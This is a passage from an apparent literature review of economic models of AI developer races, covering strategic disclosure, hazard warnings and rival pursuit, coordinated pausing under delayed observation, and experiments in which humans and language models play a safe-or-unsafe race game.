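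Capability and danger may also be correlated within a single developer. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, assumes that more advanced projects are more likely to produce dangerous findings, so a developer that reveals evidence of danger also gives its rival a reason to think the developer is ahead.

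## Will developers disclose voluntarily, and what will rivals infer?

Each model so far fixes in advance who knows what. In practice, developers often decide for themselves what to publish. Their choice depends on how they expect rivals to react, and rivals can draw conclusions from silence as well as announcements.

### Unraveling

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, describes a seller of closed boxes of apples. A box can hold up to 100 apples, and only the seller knows how many are inside. The seller may be vague but can't lie, because buyers can count the apples afterwards. If the seller promises at least six apples, buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have promised at least seven. If the seller promises nothing, buyers should assume that the box is empty. The seller therefore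 gains nothing by being vague and states the true number. Economists call this *unraveling*.

The same thing can happen in a race. Suppose a developer's capability is 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 with equal probability, it can prove its capability at no cost, and it wants its rival to be slow. The rival slows down when it thinks the developer is far ahead, and its speed is 6 minus the capability it expects. If nobody discloses, the rival expects 3 and chooses speed 3. Developers with capability 4 or 5 can slow the rival further by disclosing. Once they do, the average capability of silent developers falls to 2, so those with capability 3 disclose as well, and then those with 2. Only developers with capability 1 have no reason to disclose, so the rival can infer that a silent developer has capability 1.

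If the rival instead speeds up when it faces a strong developer, the order reverses. The weakest developers disclose first to reassure the rival, and the rival takes silence as a sign of strength.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, shows that if a salesman wants a buyer to think well of a product and can prove everything he knows about it, the buyer's equilibrium estimate of quality is exactly what full disclosure would produce. The estimate can't be lower, because the salesman would then do better by disclosing everything. It can't be higher either, because the buyer's estimates must be right on average, so if some were too high, others would have to be too low.

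In a race, the rivals who receive a disclosure are also players with private information. *Strategic Information Revelation* (Okuno-Fujiwara, Postlewaite and Suzumura, 1990) gave sufficient conditions for players to reveal everything before such a game begins. *Certifiable Pre-Play Communication* (Hagenbach, Koessler and Perez-Richet, 2014) found more general conditions and applied them to games with strategic complementarities, among others. Its appendix explains that players can enforce full disclosure by attributing any silence to a "worst case type". In the race above, this type is the weakest developer if rivals slow down in response to a strong one, and the strongest if they speed up.

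Where unraveling works, a law against false claims is enough to get developers to disclose, and a rule requiring publication changes nothing. A regulator who preferred developers to keep their capabilities private would have to forbid disclosure.

### Why silence can survive

Disclosure usually has a cost, such as staff time or an outside audit. Suppose capability is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, a developer gains 1 for each unit of capability its rival expects it to have, and proving its capability costs 0.2. Developers above some cutoff disclose, and silent ones have an average capability of half the cutoff. A developer at the cutoff therefore gains half the cutoff by disclosing, which equals the cost when the cutoff is 0.4. Developers below 0.4 stay silent, and the rival can't tell them apart.

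Developers may also lack evidence of their capability. If evidence is free but a developer has it only half the time, rivals cannot tell whether a silent developer is withholding evidence or has none. Developers with evidence then disclose it only if their capability is above about 0.41, which is also the average capability of silent developers. Milgrom's proof does not cover this case because it assumes the buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding information. He suggested relaxing that assumption but did not pursue it.

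In both examples, the strongest developers still disclose, but this relies on rivals slowing down when they learn that a developer is strong. If rivals speed up instead, developers want to prove weakness, which is much harder. A developer can demonstrate what its best public system does, but can hardly prove that it has nothing better in reserve. In Grossman's terms, it can promise "at least six apples" but not "at most six". Unraveling then can't start, because developers don't want to prove strength and can't prove weakness. They all stay silent, and rivals learn nothing from the silence.

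Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only some of the evidence. In one equilibrium, the salesman reports the most favourable items, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. A developer with ten benchmark results, whose audience will read only three, would publish its best three.

Finally, the rival's reaction may not be monotone. Suppose a developer is weak or strong with equal probability, and its rival can hurry in two ways. It can release its product early to lock in customers, which gains it 1 if the developer is weak and loses it 2 if the developer is strong. Or it can put resources into catching up, which gains it 1 if the developer is strong and loses it 2 if the developer is weak. At even odds, each option has an expected value of −0.5, so the rival does neither. Proof of either type would make the rival hurry, so both types prefer silence,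 and complete concealment is an equilibrium. Full disclosure is also an equilibrium, because if the rival takes silence as proof of weakness, it will hurry whether or not the developer discloses, and the developer may as well disclose.

### A warning with two audiences

Ding studies a disclosure that reaches defenders as well as a rival. The motivating case is Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. Defenders learned from the announcement that they had flaws to fix, and competitors learned that Anthropic had a model that could find them. OpenAI's chief executive called the announcement "fear-based marketing".

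In the model, a developer's type has three parts: whether its research is advanced, whether it has found verifiable evidence of a hazard, and how much validation and redaction a warning would require. A developer can warn only if it has such evidence, and even then it may stay silent. A warning proves that the hazard exists but doesn't directly reveal the developer's progress. Defenders respond by reducing the risk of an accident, and the rival decides whether to accelerate, which Ding calls *pursuit*, or keep to its planned pace.

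In Ding's numerical example, a developer finds evidence of a hazard 20% of the time. The developer is advanced with probability 70% if it has such evidence and 10% if not. Catching up is worth 10 to the rival if the developer is advanced and nothing otherwise. Accelerating lowers the rival's payoff by 3, plus another 3 in expected accident losses once it knows that the hazard is real. After a warning, the rival therefore gains from accelerating only if it thinks the developer is advanced with probability above 60%. It doesn't gain from accelerating without a warning.

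Pursuit costs an advanced developer 3, because it has a lead to lose, and any other developer only 1. If b is the return to warning and x is the probability that a warning leads to pursuit, a developer warns when its reporting cost is below

b − 3x if it is advanced, and b − x if it is not.

The advanced developer has the lower cutoff, so it warns less often whenever pursuit is possible. Reporting costs are uniformly distributed between 0 and 12. At b = 4, the cutoff is 2.18 for the advanced developer and 3.39 for the one behind, so given the same evidence, a developer with a reporting cost of 3 warns if it is behind but stays silent if it is advanced.

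The rival randomises because of this selection. If it never pursued, both types would warn equally often, so 70% of warnings would come from advanced developers and pursuit would be worthwhile. If it always pursued at b = 4, advanced developers would warn only a third as often as the others, so their share of warnings would fall to 44% and pursuit would not be worthwhile. The only consistent outcome is for the rival to pursue just often enough to keep the share at 60%, where it is indifferent between pursuing and not pursuing.

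### Larger rewards

Suppose a regulator raises b from 4 to 5 by subsidising warnings. If the rival's behaviour didn't change, warnings would increase by a larger proportion among advanced developers than among others, because a smaller fraction of them were already warning. The advanced share of warnings would rise from 60% to about 63%, and the rival would want to pursue after every warning. The rival therefore pursues more often, which leads some advanced developers to stop warning until their share returns to 60%. Both types still warn more than before the subsidy, and the rival is more likely to pursue after each warning.

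The table shows Ding's example with subsidies ranging from none to large. The percentages of developers that warn are shares of those with evidence of a hazard. The last row compares accident risk with what it would be if nobody could warn.

| Return to warning (b) | 0.75 (no subsidy) | 2.475 | 4 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced developers that warn | 3.4% | 11.3% | 18.2% | 33.3% |
| Other developers that warn | 5.3% | 17.5% | 28.3% | 50.0% |
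| Chance that a developer that warns is advanced | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60.9% |
| Chance that a warning leads to pursuit | 11.4% | 37.5% | 60.6% | 100% |
| Change in accident risk (percentage points) | −0.020 | −0.039 | −0.024 | +0.077 |

A warning lowers the probability of an accident by 3 percentage points because defenders act on it, while pursuit raises that probability by 4 points. Warnings therefore reduce risk as long as fewer than 75% of them lead to pursuit. That share reaches 75% at b = 4.95, and the best return is half that value, 2.475. Once b reaches 6.6, pursuit is certain and can't become more likely, so the advanced share of warnings begins to increase.

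The gain in safety is more than a third smaller in the third column of numbers than in the second, but an auditor who checked only that published warnings were accurate and that the mix of developers behind them was stable would see no difference. The share stays exactly constant only because there is a single rival whose threshold for pursuit is known. If the rival's costs are uncertain, Ding finds that the share rises with the subsidy, but by less than it would if the rival's behaviour stayed the same.

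Rivals learn little from silence in this model. The rival initially puts the probability that the developer is advanced at 22%. At b = 4, a warning raises this to 60%, but silence lowers it only to about 20%, because most silent developers have no evidence to report and many of the others would lose more than they gain by reporting.

### The guarantee without subsidies

If developers warn only because they want to prevent an accident, warnings always lower the risk, however the rival reacts. Let σ be the reduction in accident risk from a warning, d the increase from pursuit, and L the developer's own loss from an accident. Let J be its purely commercial loss from pursuit, and k its reporting cost. Without a subsidy, it warns only if

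L(σ − dx) ≥ k + Jx.

The right side is positive for almost every developer that warns, so σ must exceed dx. A developer that warns despite the drawbacks must therefore expect the warning to do more good than harm, even counting the pursuit it provokes.

The argument holds only if the accident that defenders work to prevent is the same one that pursuit makes more likely, and if that accident harms the developer. It fails if a warning protects the developer's own customers while pursuit endangers other people. It can also fail if warnings bring publicity or legal protection, which work like a subsidy. The guarantee doesn't cover the Mythos announcement if it was partly marketing, as OpenAI's chief executive suggested.

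Even where the guarantee holds, there may be too few warnings. In the table, the reduction in risk without a subsidy is only about half the largest possible reduction. Developers ignore the losses an accident would cause others, so a limited subsidy helps when the developers' own stake is small enough.

When b is at most 1, as it is in the example without a subsidy, there is another equilibrium in which nobody warns, because each developer expects its rival to treat any warning as proof of advanced research and to pursue. Ding argues that this belief is unreasonable. A less advanced developer would gain from warning under a wider range of rival reactions than an advanced one would, so the rival should attribute an unexpected warning to a less advanced developer. Pursuit would then be unattractive, and the silence would break down.

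### Confidential warnings

Suppose developers can also warn defenders through a confidential channel that the rival can't see. A confidential warning reaches fewer defenders than a public one, so it lowers accident risk by 2 percentage points instead of 3. With the same subsidy as before, its return is 3.75, compared with 4 for a public warning.

Let x be the probability that the rival pursues after a public warning. An advanced developer that warns confidentially gives up 0.25 but avoids an expected loss of 3x from pursuit. If x were above 0.25/3, or 8.3%, every advanced developer that warned would do so confidentially. Only less advanced developers would then warn publicly, and the rival would have no reason to pursue. If x were below 8.3%, no advanced developer would use the confidential channel, and the rival would pursue after every public warning. Both cases contradict the assumed value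 of x, so the rival must pursue after 8.3% of public warnings, down from 60.6%.

About a third of the advanced developers that warn now do so confidentially, while all the less advanced developers that warn do so publicly. Advanced developers still issue 60% of public warnings, because otherwise the rival would not be indifferent. Both types warn more often than before. Among developers with evidence, 31% of the advanced and 33% of the less advanced now warn. Accident risk falls by 0.159 percentage points, more than six times the reduction from public warnings alone.

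The channel also limits the damage from excessive subsidies. If both kinds of warning earn the same reward, raising it doesn't widen the gap of 0.25 between them, so pursuit can't rise above 8.3%. This example has a second equilibrium, in which developers warn only in confidence because they expect any public warning to provoke pursuit. It lowers accident risk by 0.125 percentage points, still about five times as much as public warnings alone.

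With the same numbers, the effect of compulsory warnings could depend heavily on the channel. If every developer with evidence had to publish it, 70% of warnings would come from advanced developers, and the rival would pursue every time. Accident risk would rise by 0.2 percentage points. Compulsory confidential reports that prompted the narrower response would lower it by 0.4 points. This assumes that the reports never leak and that developers keep looking for hazards once they must report them.

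### Announcements that deter

In Ding's model, a rival that learns of a developer's progress speeds up because it still has a chance to catch up. Ding notes that if the lead were insurmountable, the news would discourage the rival instead, and advanced developers would have more reason to disclose their progress. In recent work that Ding cites, Kocourek and Kováč examine when revealing progress makes a rival give up.

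An earlier version, *Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race* (Kocourek, 2021), shows that one announcement can have both effects. In its model, two firms each need two breakthroughs to win a patent, and they choose their effort continuously. A firm can prove its first breakthrough without giving away the technology, but it can't prove that it hasn't had one.

Kocourek first solves the race assuming everyone's progress is public. A firm still looking for its first breakthrough tries less hard if its rival already has one, because it is less likely to win. A firm that has its first breakthrough tries harder if its rival has one too, because the race is now close. For one set of parameters, effort falls from 0.34 to 0.24 in the first case and rises from 0.53 to 0.72 in the second. A firm thinking of announcing a breakthrough must therefore guess whether its rival already has one. Announcing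 also has a lasting drawback, because a rival that knows where the firm stands will never reveal its own progress in return.

The outcome depends on how hard the research is, measured by αr/v, where α is the cost of effort, r is the rate at which firms discount the future and v is the value of the patent. Kocourek finds numerically that:

- below about 0.111, firms never reveal a first breakthrough, because the rival probably has one already or soon will;
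- above about 0.171, a firm reveals its breakthrough at once unless its rival has done so first;
- in between, firms randomise for a while, each hoping that the other will reveal first, and then stop revealing altogether.

A more valuable prize lowers αr/v, which gives firms more reason to stay silent. Firms earn more when disclosure is voluntary than when it is compulsory, at any level of difficulty, but this comparison counts only their profits, not any risk to others.

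Gill (2004), in *Strategic Disclosure of Intermediate Research Results*, finds that a leading innovator sometimes publishes results that help its rival, because publishing signals commitment to the project and may lead the rival to quit. In *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016), disclosing the first stage of a project secures its value for the firm but may also let competitors start on the second stage immediately, eliminating the firm's lead.

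### Concealment when the stakes are high

Even if no technology leaks, a rival that learns how far along a developer is can choose a better plan. Kim and Poggi (2025), in *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races*, study two firms that can either develop a product with an old technology or first look for a new one that makes development faster. Suppose development takes an average of five years with the old technology and one year with the new one, which takes an average of two and a half years to find, so looking for the new technology is faster overall. But once one firm has found it and is about a year from finishing, the other wins only 14% of the time if it keeps looking, compared with 17% if it switches to the old technology. Kim and Poggi call this switch a *fall-back strategy*. If the first firm keeps its discovery secret, the other doesn't know when to switch.

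Patents complicate the choice because a firm that patents its discovery can license it, which speeds up development at both firms, but applying for the patent reveals the firm's progress. The rival can then fall back on the old technology if it dislikes the terms, which limits how much the discoverer can charge. Kim and Poggi find that firms conceal their discoveries when the prize is large and a firm that keeps a discovery secret has a good chance of retaining the right to use it if its rival patents it later. With the same legal protection but a moderate prize, they patent and license, and innovation is faster. *Preemption Games with Private Information* also finds that stronger patent rights need not lead to more disclosure.

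Kocourek thus reaches a similar conclusion to Kim and Poggi, but by a different route. If these results carry over to AI, where developers expect a very large prize, developers will probably keep much of their progress secret. Developers in Ding's model still issue warnings because doing so lowers the chance of an accident that would hurt them too.

Subsidies for disclosure can also backfire when rivals learn about a common risk. Bobtcheff, Lévy and Mariotti, in *Information Disclosure in Preemption Races*, return to the race to invest first in a risky project. When the firms are identical and the winner takes everything, how much they disclose doesn't affect welfare. When some disclose more than others, welfare is highest if they differ as much as possible, so pushing all of them towards openness can reduce welfare. If firms choose their own disclosure policies, a moderate subsidy is best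 because it leads them to choose differently. Ding also favours a limited subsidy when developers have little to lose from an accident, but limits it because each warning provokes pursuit.

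## Is it different when rivals can watch each other's progress over time?

So far, disclosure has mostly meant revealing a developer's type, such as its capability or the dangers it has found. A developer could also reveal an action, such as pausing a training run. In a model where all developers choose once and simultaneously, they see each other's actions too late to respond. If they can watch each other over time, one developer's restraint can lead another to hold back too.

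In the original rush-or-care example with public types, there is an equilibrium in which both developers rush and another in which both take care. Now suppose that developer 1 chooses first and developer 2 sees its choice. If developer 1 takes care, developer 2 does too, because rushing would lower its payoff by a net 1 or 3, depending on its type. If developer 1 rushes, developer 2 rushes. Developer 1 is therefore choosing between joint care and joint rushing. It does worse by rushing against a careful rival than under joint care, and assuming that a rival's rushing hurts it, joint rushing is even worse. So it takes care, and the equilibrium in which both rush disappears.

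This works because rushing is a complement. The swapped numbers make it a substitute, so developer 2 would do the opposite of whatever it saw developer 1 do, and developer 1 would therefore rush.

### A stop that the rival sees

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh start from this exchange in *Racing to Ruin* and study how far two developers go before they stop.

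Both developers advance at the same constant speed, and stopping is permanent. A disaster that ends both developers' profits can strike at any moment, but only while at least one of them is still advancing. A developer that stops alone therefore gives up further progress without removing the danger. The rate of disaster, called the *hazard*, depends only on the leader's technology.

The model assumes that profits are log-supermodular in the two technologies, which means the proportional gain from advancing is at least as large when the rival is more advanced. It also has a single-crossing condition, which compares levels of technology, whereas Athey's compares types. If the rival has stopped, the proportional gain from advancing, minus the hazard, must fall as the remaining developer advances. That developer therefore continues until the hazard equals the proportional gain, and then stops.

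Together, these assumptions imply a ceiling on technology that neither developer passes in any equilibrium. The ceiling is the first level at which two evenly matched developers would each gain no more, proportionally, from advancing than they lose to the hazard. Suppose both are still active there. If one stops, the other sees this and stops too, because it has no reason to go on alone. Continuing would be worth less to the first developer than this joint stop, even in the best case, where its rival's technology doesn't advance.

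The last developer to stop also reaches at least the level at which it would have stopped if its rival had stayed at its starting level. The rival is actually at or above that starting level, so by log-supermodularity the developer has at least as much reason to continue.

In one example, developers compete for market share under a logistic success function with a decisiveness of 1. The value of the market to a developer grows at a rate of 0.3 with its own technology, and the hazard starts at 0.2 and grows at a rate of 0.4. These values put the floor at 1.91 and the ceiling at 3.47. In one equilibrium, both developers stop at the ceiling, where the hazard is four times its starting level. If they could commit to a common stopping point, they would choose 1.01, because neither gains market share when both advance together. Perfect observation therefore prevents an endless race, but the race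 can still go much further than either developer would like.

When rivals can observe each other, the shared loss also affects a developer's choice, because the developer can end the danger by visibly stopping. In the deployment example, the loss did not affect that choice if the rival was certain to deploy.

However, the result depends on the kind of danger. The hazard may persist at whatever level the race has reached, even after both developers have stopped. In that case, according to *Racing to Ruin*, developers compare the proportional gain with λ′/(r + λ), where λ is the hazard, λ′ is the rate at which it rises, and r is the discount rate. In the market-share example, this ratio never reaches 0.4, while the gain for evenly matched developers is 0.8, so there is no ceiling. Raising the hazard by the same amount at every level would lower the ratio further, because developers already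 facing severe danger have less of a future to protect.

### When a stop takes time to notice

Suppose that a developer learns that its rival has stopped only after a random delay. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, a developer's profits grow at a rate of 0.5 as it advances and shrink at a rate of 0.25 as its rival advances. The discount rate is 0.1, and the hazard is constant at 1, so disaster arrives after one unit of time on average. Since the hazard exceeds the gain from advancing, both developers would stop immediately if they could see each other perfectly.

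In multiples of current profit, a joint stop is worth 10 to each developer, and racing until disaster is worth 1.18. Stopping alone is worth only 0.74 if the rival never notices. If the rival notices after an average delay of 2, stopping first is worth 3.24, more than racing. That value falls to 1.18 when the average delay reaches 15. With longer delays, there is an equilibrium in which both developers race until disaster, but equilibria in which both stop remain.

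A joint stop is worth so much more than racing that even a small chance of the rival noticing in time justifies stopping. This is why stopping is worthwhile with a delay of 15, even though disaster arrives after an average of 1. If the future were less valuable, detection would have to be faster.

Faster detection rules out endless racing, but each developer would still rather stop second, since it can keep advancing until it notices that its rival has stopped. When detection delays are short, this advantage is worth about 7.5 times the average delay. Each unit of time that both keep racing lowers each developer's payoff by about 7.5, so neither is willing to hold out for much longer than the average delay in the hope that its rival stops first.

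More generally, Fudenberg and Koh prove that when detection is fast enough, the expected overshoot beyond the ceiling is at most on the order of the average delay, whichever equilibrium the developers play. The proof also needs limits on how the hazard and competitive losses behave late in the race. Their explicit bound is loose, allowing an expected overshoot of up to 0.18 for an average delay of 0.01 in this example.

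### When a rival might never stop

A developer may also doubt that its rival would respond sensibly to a stop. In the next version of the model, each developer is rational with probability p and otherwise "crazy", meaning it never stops. Rational developers can coordinate in two ways, which require different amounts of trust. We can work out both amounts for an average delay of 2.

One developer can stop first and rely on a rational rival to follow. Stopping first is worth 3.24 if the rival is rational and 0.74 if it is crazy, compared with 1.18 from racing until disaster. It is therefore worthwhile when p, the probability that the rival is rational, is at least 17.4%.

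Alternatively, rational developers can all stop at the same known date. A developer might then want to keep going until it confirms that its rival has stopped. Waiting for confirmation lowers its payoff from 10 to 5.45 against a rational rival, and raises it from 0.74 to 1.18 against a crazy one. The developer is therefore willing to stop without confirmation when p, the probability that its rival is rational, is at least 8.7%.

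This gives three zones of trust:

- Below 8.7%, both developers race until disaster in every equilibrium.
- Between 8.7% and 17.4%, there is an equilibrium in which rational developers stop at once and another in which nobody stops.
- Above 17.4%, there is a limit on how likely two rational developers are to race forever. At p = 50%, this probability is at most 4% in any equilibrium.

Faster detection makes it easier to stop first, because a rational rival follows sooner, but stopping together becomes harder because each side loses less by waiting for confirmation. The table shows the results when p is 8.3%.

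| Average delay | Trust needed to stop together | Trust needed to stop first | Result when p is 8.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.5% | 23.8% | Stopping at once and never stopping are both equilibria |
| 1 | 12.2% | 11.1% | Nobody ever stops |
| 0.4 | 21.3% | 7.2% | Stopping first is worthwhile |

At this level of trust, early stopping is no longer an equilibrium when the average delay falls below about 2.3. Stopping becomes possible again below about 0.56, but it is not guaranteed. At a delay of 0.4, two rational developers race forever with probability at most 75%, and even instant detection lowers that limit only to 30%.

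Every equilibrium here is monotone if we rank crazy developers above rational ones and treat a later stop as a higher action, because crazy developers never stop. But as detection gets faster, the chance of stopping first disappears and then returns. As in the static races, monotone play doesn't determine whether more transparency makes the race safer.

### Slowing down without stopping

In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, restraint can be less drastic than a permanent stop, because developers can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1. Developers *pace* when they advance at g and *race* when they advance at 1. Disaster threatens only when the leader gets ahead of safety research, and both racing and pacing are equilibria when the hazard lies between a lower and an upper cutoff.

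The two cutoffs come from what a developer gives up by slowing down. A developer's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a rate β. A leader that paces while its rival races gives up profit growth of (1 − g)α. If both pace, each gives up only (1 − g)(α − β), because the rival's slower progress lowers its profits less. When the hazard is constant, these two quantities are the upper and lower cutoffs. If the hazard lies between them, a developer is better off pacing only if its rival paces too.

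With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Suppose the hazard is 0.9, the discount rate is 3, and the leader is level with safety research but 0.1 ahead of its rival. If the leader races from the start, it gets 0.345 times its current profit. If it instead paces until its rival catches up, it gets 0.370 times that profit if both then pace, and 0.340 times if both then race. Whether pacing is better than racing for the leader therefore depends on what the two firms do after the rival catches up.

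When the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, developers who can tell when a rival speeds up can sustain pacing by threatening to race forever if anyone does. This works exactly when each developer prefers joint pacing to joint racing. Visibility therefore makes pacing possible at intermediate hazards, but racing remains an equilibrium.

### Hidden internal progress

Developers often have internal models more capable than the ones they have released. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed lag between developing a capability and deploying it. Rivals see the capability only at deployment, which is also when it begins to affect profits and risk. A developer that secretly races can therefore build a lead before anybody responds. The longest lag that still allows pacing, with the same numbers as before and a constant hazard, is as follows.

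| Hazard | Longest lag compatible with pacing |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | None |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | Any |

At a hazard of 0.9, a developer that races secretly for 0.61 units of time gains a lead of 0.30 over a rival that paces. Its profits are then about 36% higher than in an even race, until disaster strikes. If the rival took longer to find out, this gain would outweigh the danger. At a hazard of 0.6, racing is less dangerous, so developers keep pacing only if rivals would discover a secret race much sooner.

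Fudenberg and Koh conclude that developers can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, for instance by letting an outside evaluator such as METR track it. This works as disclosure of an action, though it sounds like disclosure of a type. Capability in their model is the sum of past speeds, so a series of readings reveals whether a developer has sped up, which a single reading of an unknown starting level would not do.

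The monitoring also has to cover how fast the labs go. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, provides for safety controls and audits but doesn't address speed. In the model of *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, such an agreement doesn't slow the race, because each lab still gains as much from going faster as before. The model also gives a reason not to rely on reciprocity, though in it labs set their speed only once. If one lab alone slows to the speed that would be best for all of them, its rivals slow down only part of the way to that speed.

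Publishing research findings has a different effect from monitoring. If every lab published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and the labs in that model would slow to the pace a common rule would set. The most dangerous period of development would then last 69 months instead of 18. Actual open-source releases fall short of this because they come late and labs keep some research private.

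### Developers with different capabilities

Neither of Fudenberg and Koh's models includes private information about capabilities at the start. In *Racing to Ruin*, the only private type is whether a developer is rational, and in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, both developers know each other's starting positions. The results therefore don't overturn the static comparison between private and public capabilities. They show that visible actions can support a safer equilibrium when one developer's restraint encourages the other's, which is separate from any benefit of knowing a rival's type.

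Private capability could still determine whether a developer stops when it sees a rival stop. In the earlier example with a hazard of 1, some developers might be capable enough for their profits to grow at a rate of 1.05 as they advance, while others have the original rate of 0.5. A developer with the lower rate would stop after seeing a rival stop, but one with the higher rate would continue because its gain exceeds the hazard. The more capable type takes the higher action, as in a monotone equilibrium.

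A developer considering stopping first would then face much the same gamble as against a rival that might be crazy. If the average delay were 2 and both would otherwise race until disaster, stopping first would be worthwhile only if the rival had at least a 17.4% chance of being the type that follows. Stopping first would be more attractive with proof that the rival was that type, but this is again harder to provide than proof that the rival was the more capable type, which would rule out stopping first.

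Differences in capability would also make it harder to tell when a rival has departed from an agreed pace. Mertens and colleagues found that efficiency varies widely even between one company's own models, so a sudden improvement may come from a better method instead of extra effort. A rival that watched only capability could mistake such an improvement for a broken promise and start racing. Monitoring computing power as well would help to distinguish better methods from extra effort.

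## How well do the assumptions fit real developers and real disclosure rules?

The theory describes developers who know their own capability, guess at their rivals' and choose how careful to be. No experiment has yet reproduced that situation. But experiments in which people raced each other for money bear on some of the assumptions, as does evidence that thousands of firms revised their plans after learning what their competitors were doing.

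### People in a race they can see

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people online for *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (released July 2026), and 340 finished. Participants played in pairs, each as a company choosing safe or unsafe development in every round. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved them 1.5 steps and immediately paid 1.4 more, whatever the other player did. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, and whoever had gone further won a prize of 100.

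The winner could then lose everything. The probability was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The loser faced no such risk.

Fernández Domingos and Han had registered two main predictions in advance: people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and their attitudes to risk, measured by a separate gamble, would predict their choices. Neither held. The group with a 10% maximum, added later, did choose unsafe development more often than the others. (One figure caption has this the wrong way round, but the regressions and the test statistics agree on the direction.)

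The result in the title comes from an exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions. The best predictor of an unsafe choice was the rival's previous move. For a participant who had just played safe in a level race, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just played unsafe. This pattern resembles strategic complementarity. The immediate gain from an unsafe choice is 1.4 whether the rival plays safe or unsafe, so the reaction must come from the contest for the prize or from a wish to retaliate.

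The effect of race position depends on what the players had just done. Adding the coefficients of the fullest regression gives the following changes in the odds of an unsafe choice.

| Choices in the previous round | Effect of being one step further ahead |
|---|---|
| Both safe | −26% |
| Participant safe, rival unsafe | −8% |
| Participant unsafe, rival safe | +19% |
| Both unsafe | +23% |

Falling behind is associated with unsafe choices in the top two rows and with safer ones in the bottom two. Even the first row's result is fragile, since its p-value rises from 0.048 to 0.113 if the regression leaves out each participant's first choice. So players in this race did not consistently become safer or less safe as they fell behind. Selection may partly explain this, because unsafe choices move a player ahead and habitually unsafe players often end up leading.

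The top row resembles the safety race. A weak developer in that race cuts safety because it rarely wins and so rarely suffers the consequences of its carelessness, and a participant who was behind in the experiment had the same reason. But a setback in the experiment hurt only the winner, whereas a disaster in the safety race hurts everyone.

More importantly, players in the experiment had no private types. Both started level with the same options, and each could see the other's progress, past choices and accumulated risk, so any difference in position came from earlier moves that both could see. A direct test of monotone play would give each participant a random capability that only they could see. Showing a second group both capabilities would also test disclosure.

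Laggards don't always speed up. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, a laboratory experiment with complete information, effort was highest when players were tied, lower among leaders and lowest among followers. *The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation* reports that stronger competition raised research spending by firms that were level and reduced it among those behind. The cost of speed probably explains much of the difference between these results and those of the AI race experiment. Participants in a patent race pay for extra effort, so a laggard may give up, as in Hirshleifer's contests. In the AI race experiment, the faster option also paid more immediately, and catching up cost nothing.

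### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) put seven language models into the same game and compared 420 sequences of play, 60 from each model, with the 340 human ones. Over the first five rounds, people chose unsafe development 56% of the time, while the models ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average, at 54%, but it responded only weakly to its opponent's last move, which was the best predictor of people's choices.

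Race position had no consistent effect in the versions with three to five players. Without further instructions, GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 20% of the time when leading and 33% when last. When the prompt described its company's executive as tolerant of risk, the order reversed, with 63% when leading and 50% when last. Pham and colleagues suspect a selection effect here too. Position hardly mattered for GPT-5.4-nano. Changing the description of the executive from the most cautious to the boldest raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points among the models tested on it.

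Equilibrium analysis also assumes that players can work out the expected payoffs of their actions. Pham and colleagues tested this in an older and smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly updated the state of the race only 22% of the time and correctly calculated expected payoffs only 17% of the time. The seven newer models may well do better, but their behaviour changes so much with the prompt that simulated races are a poor substitute for evidence about developers. Like the human version, this game leaves out uncertainty about real capabilities.

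### Firms that learn what competitors are doing

Field experiments with firms come closer to disclosure, because the firms don't initially know what their competitors do. *The Innovation Race* (Cullen, Faia and colleagues, 2025) used a Bank of Italy survey in which about 3,080 firms answered the relevant questions. Each firm guessed what share of similar firms used AI or robotics. A random half then learned the actual share in their sector and size class, and all firms reported what they expected competitors to do by 2027 and what they planned themselves.

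Firms had underestimated their competitors' adoption by 25 percentage points on average. The information raised the share planning to use robotics from 37.6% to 44.3%. Cullen and colleagues estimate that each extra percentage point of expected adoption by competitors made a firm 0.7 percentage points more likely to plan to use robotics. The effects on plans to use AI were not statistically significant, at +2.1 points for predictive AI and −0.2 for generative AI. But the 90% confidence intervals extend up to +7.4 and +5.1, so an effect nearly as large as the one for robotics remains possible.

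A larger study by an overlapping team, *Innovation without borders?*, did find an effect for AI. Baumann, Cullen and colleagues ran a similar experiment in late 2025 with 3,316 firms in twelve euro area countries. Firms that received the information planned to devote 10.1% of their investment to AI, compared with 8.3% among the others. An extra percentage point of AI investment that a firm expected from domestic competitors raised its own planned share by 0.57 points, while news about foreign competitors had no significant effect. The Italian study measured whether a firm would use AI at all, whereas this one measured how much it would invest.

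These results suggest that investments in AI are complements among firms that use it. However, a firm may follow its competitors because it fears falling behind (strategic complementarity) or because their choices suggest that the technology works (learning about a common value). Baumann and colleagues find stronger reactions in less concentrated domestic markets, which points to competition. Cullen and colleagues find effects in concentrated markets too, and conclude that learning plays some part.

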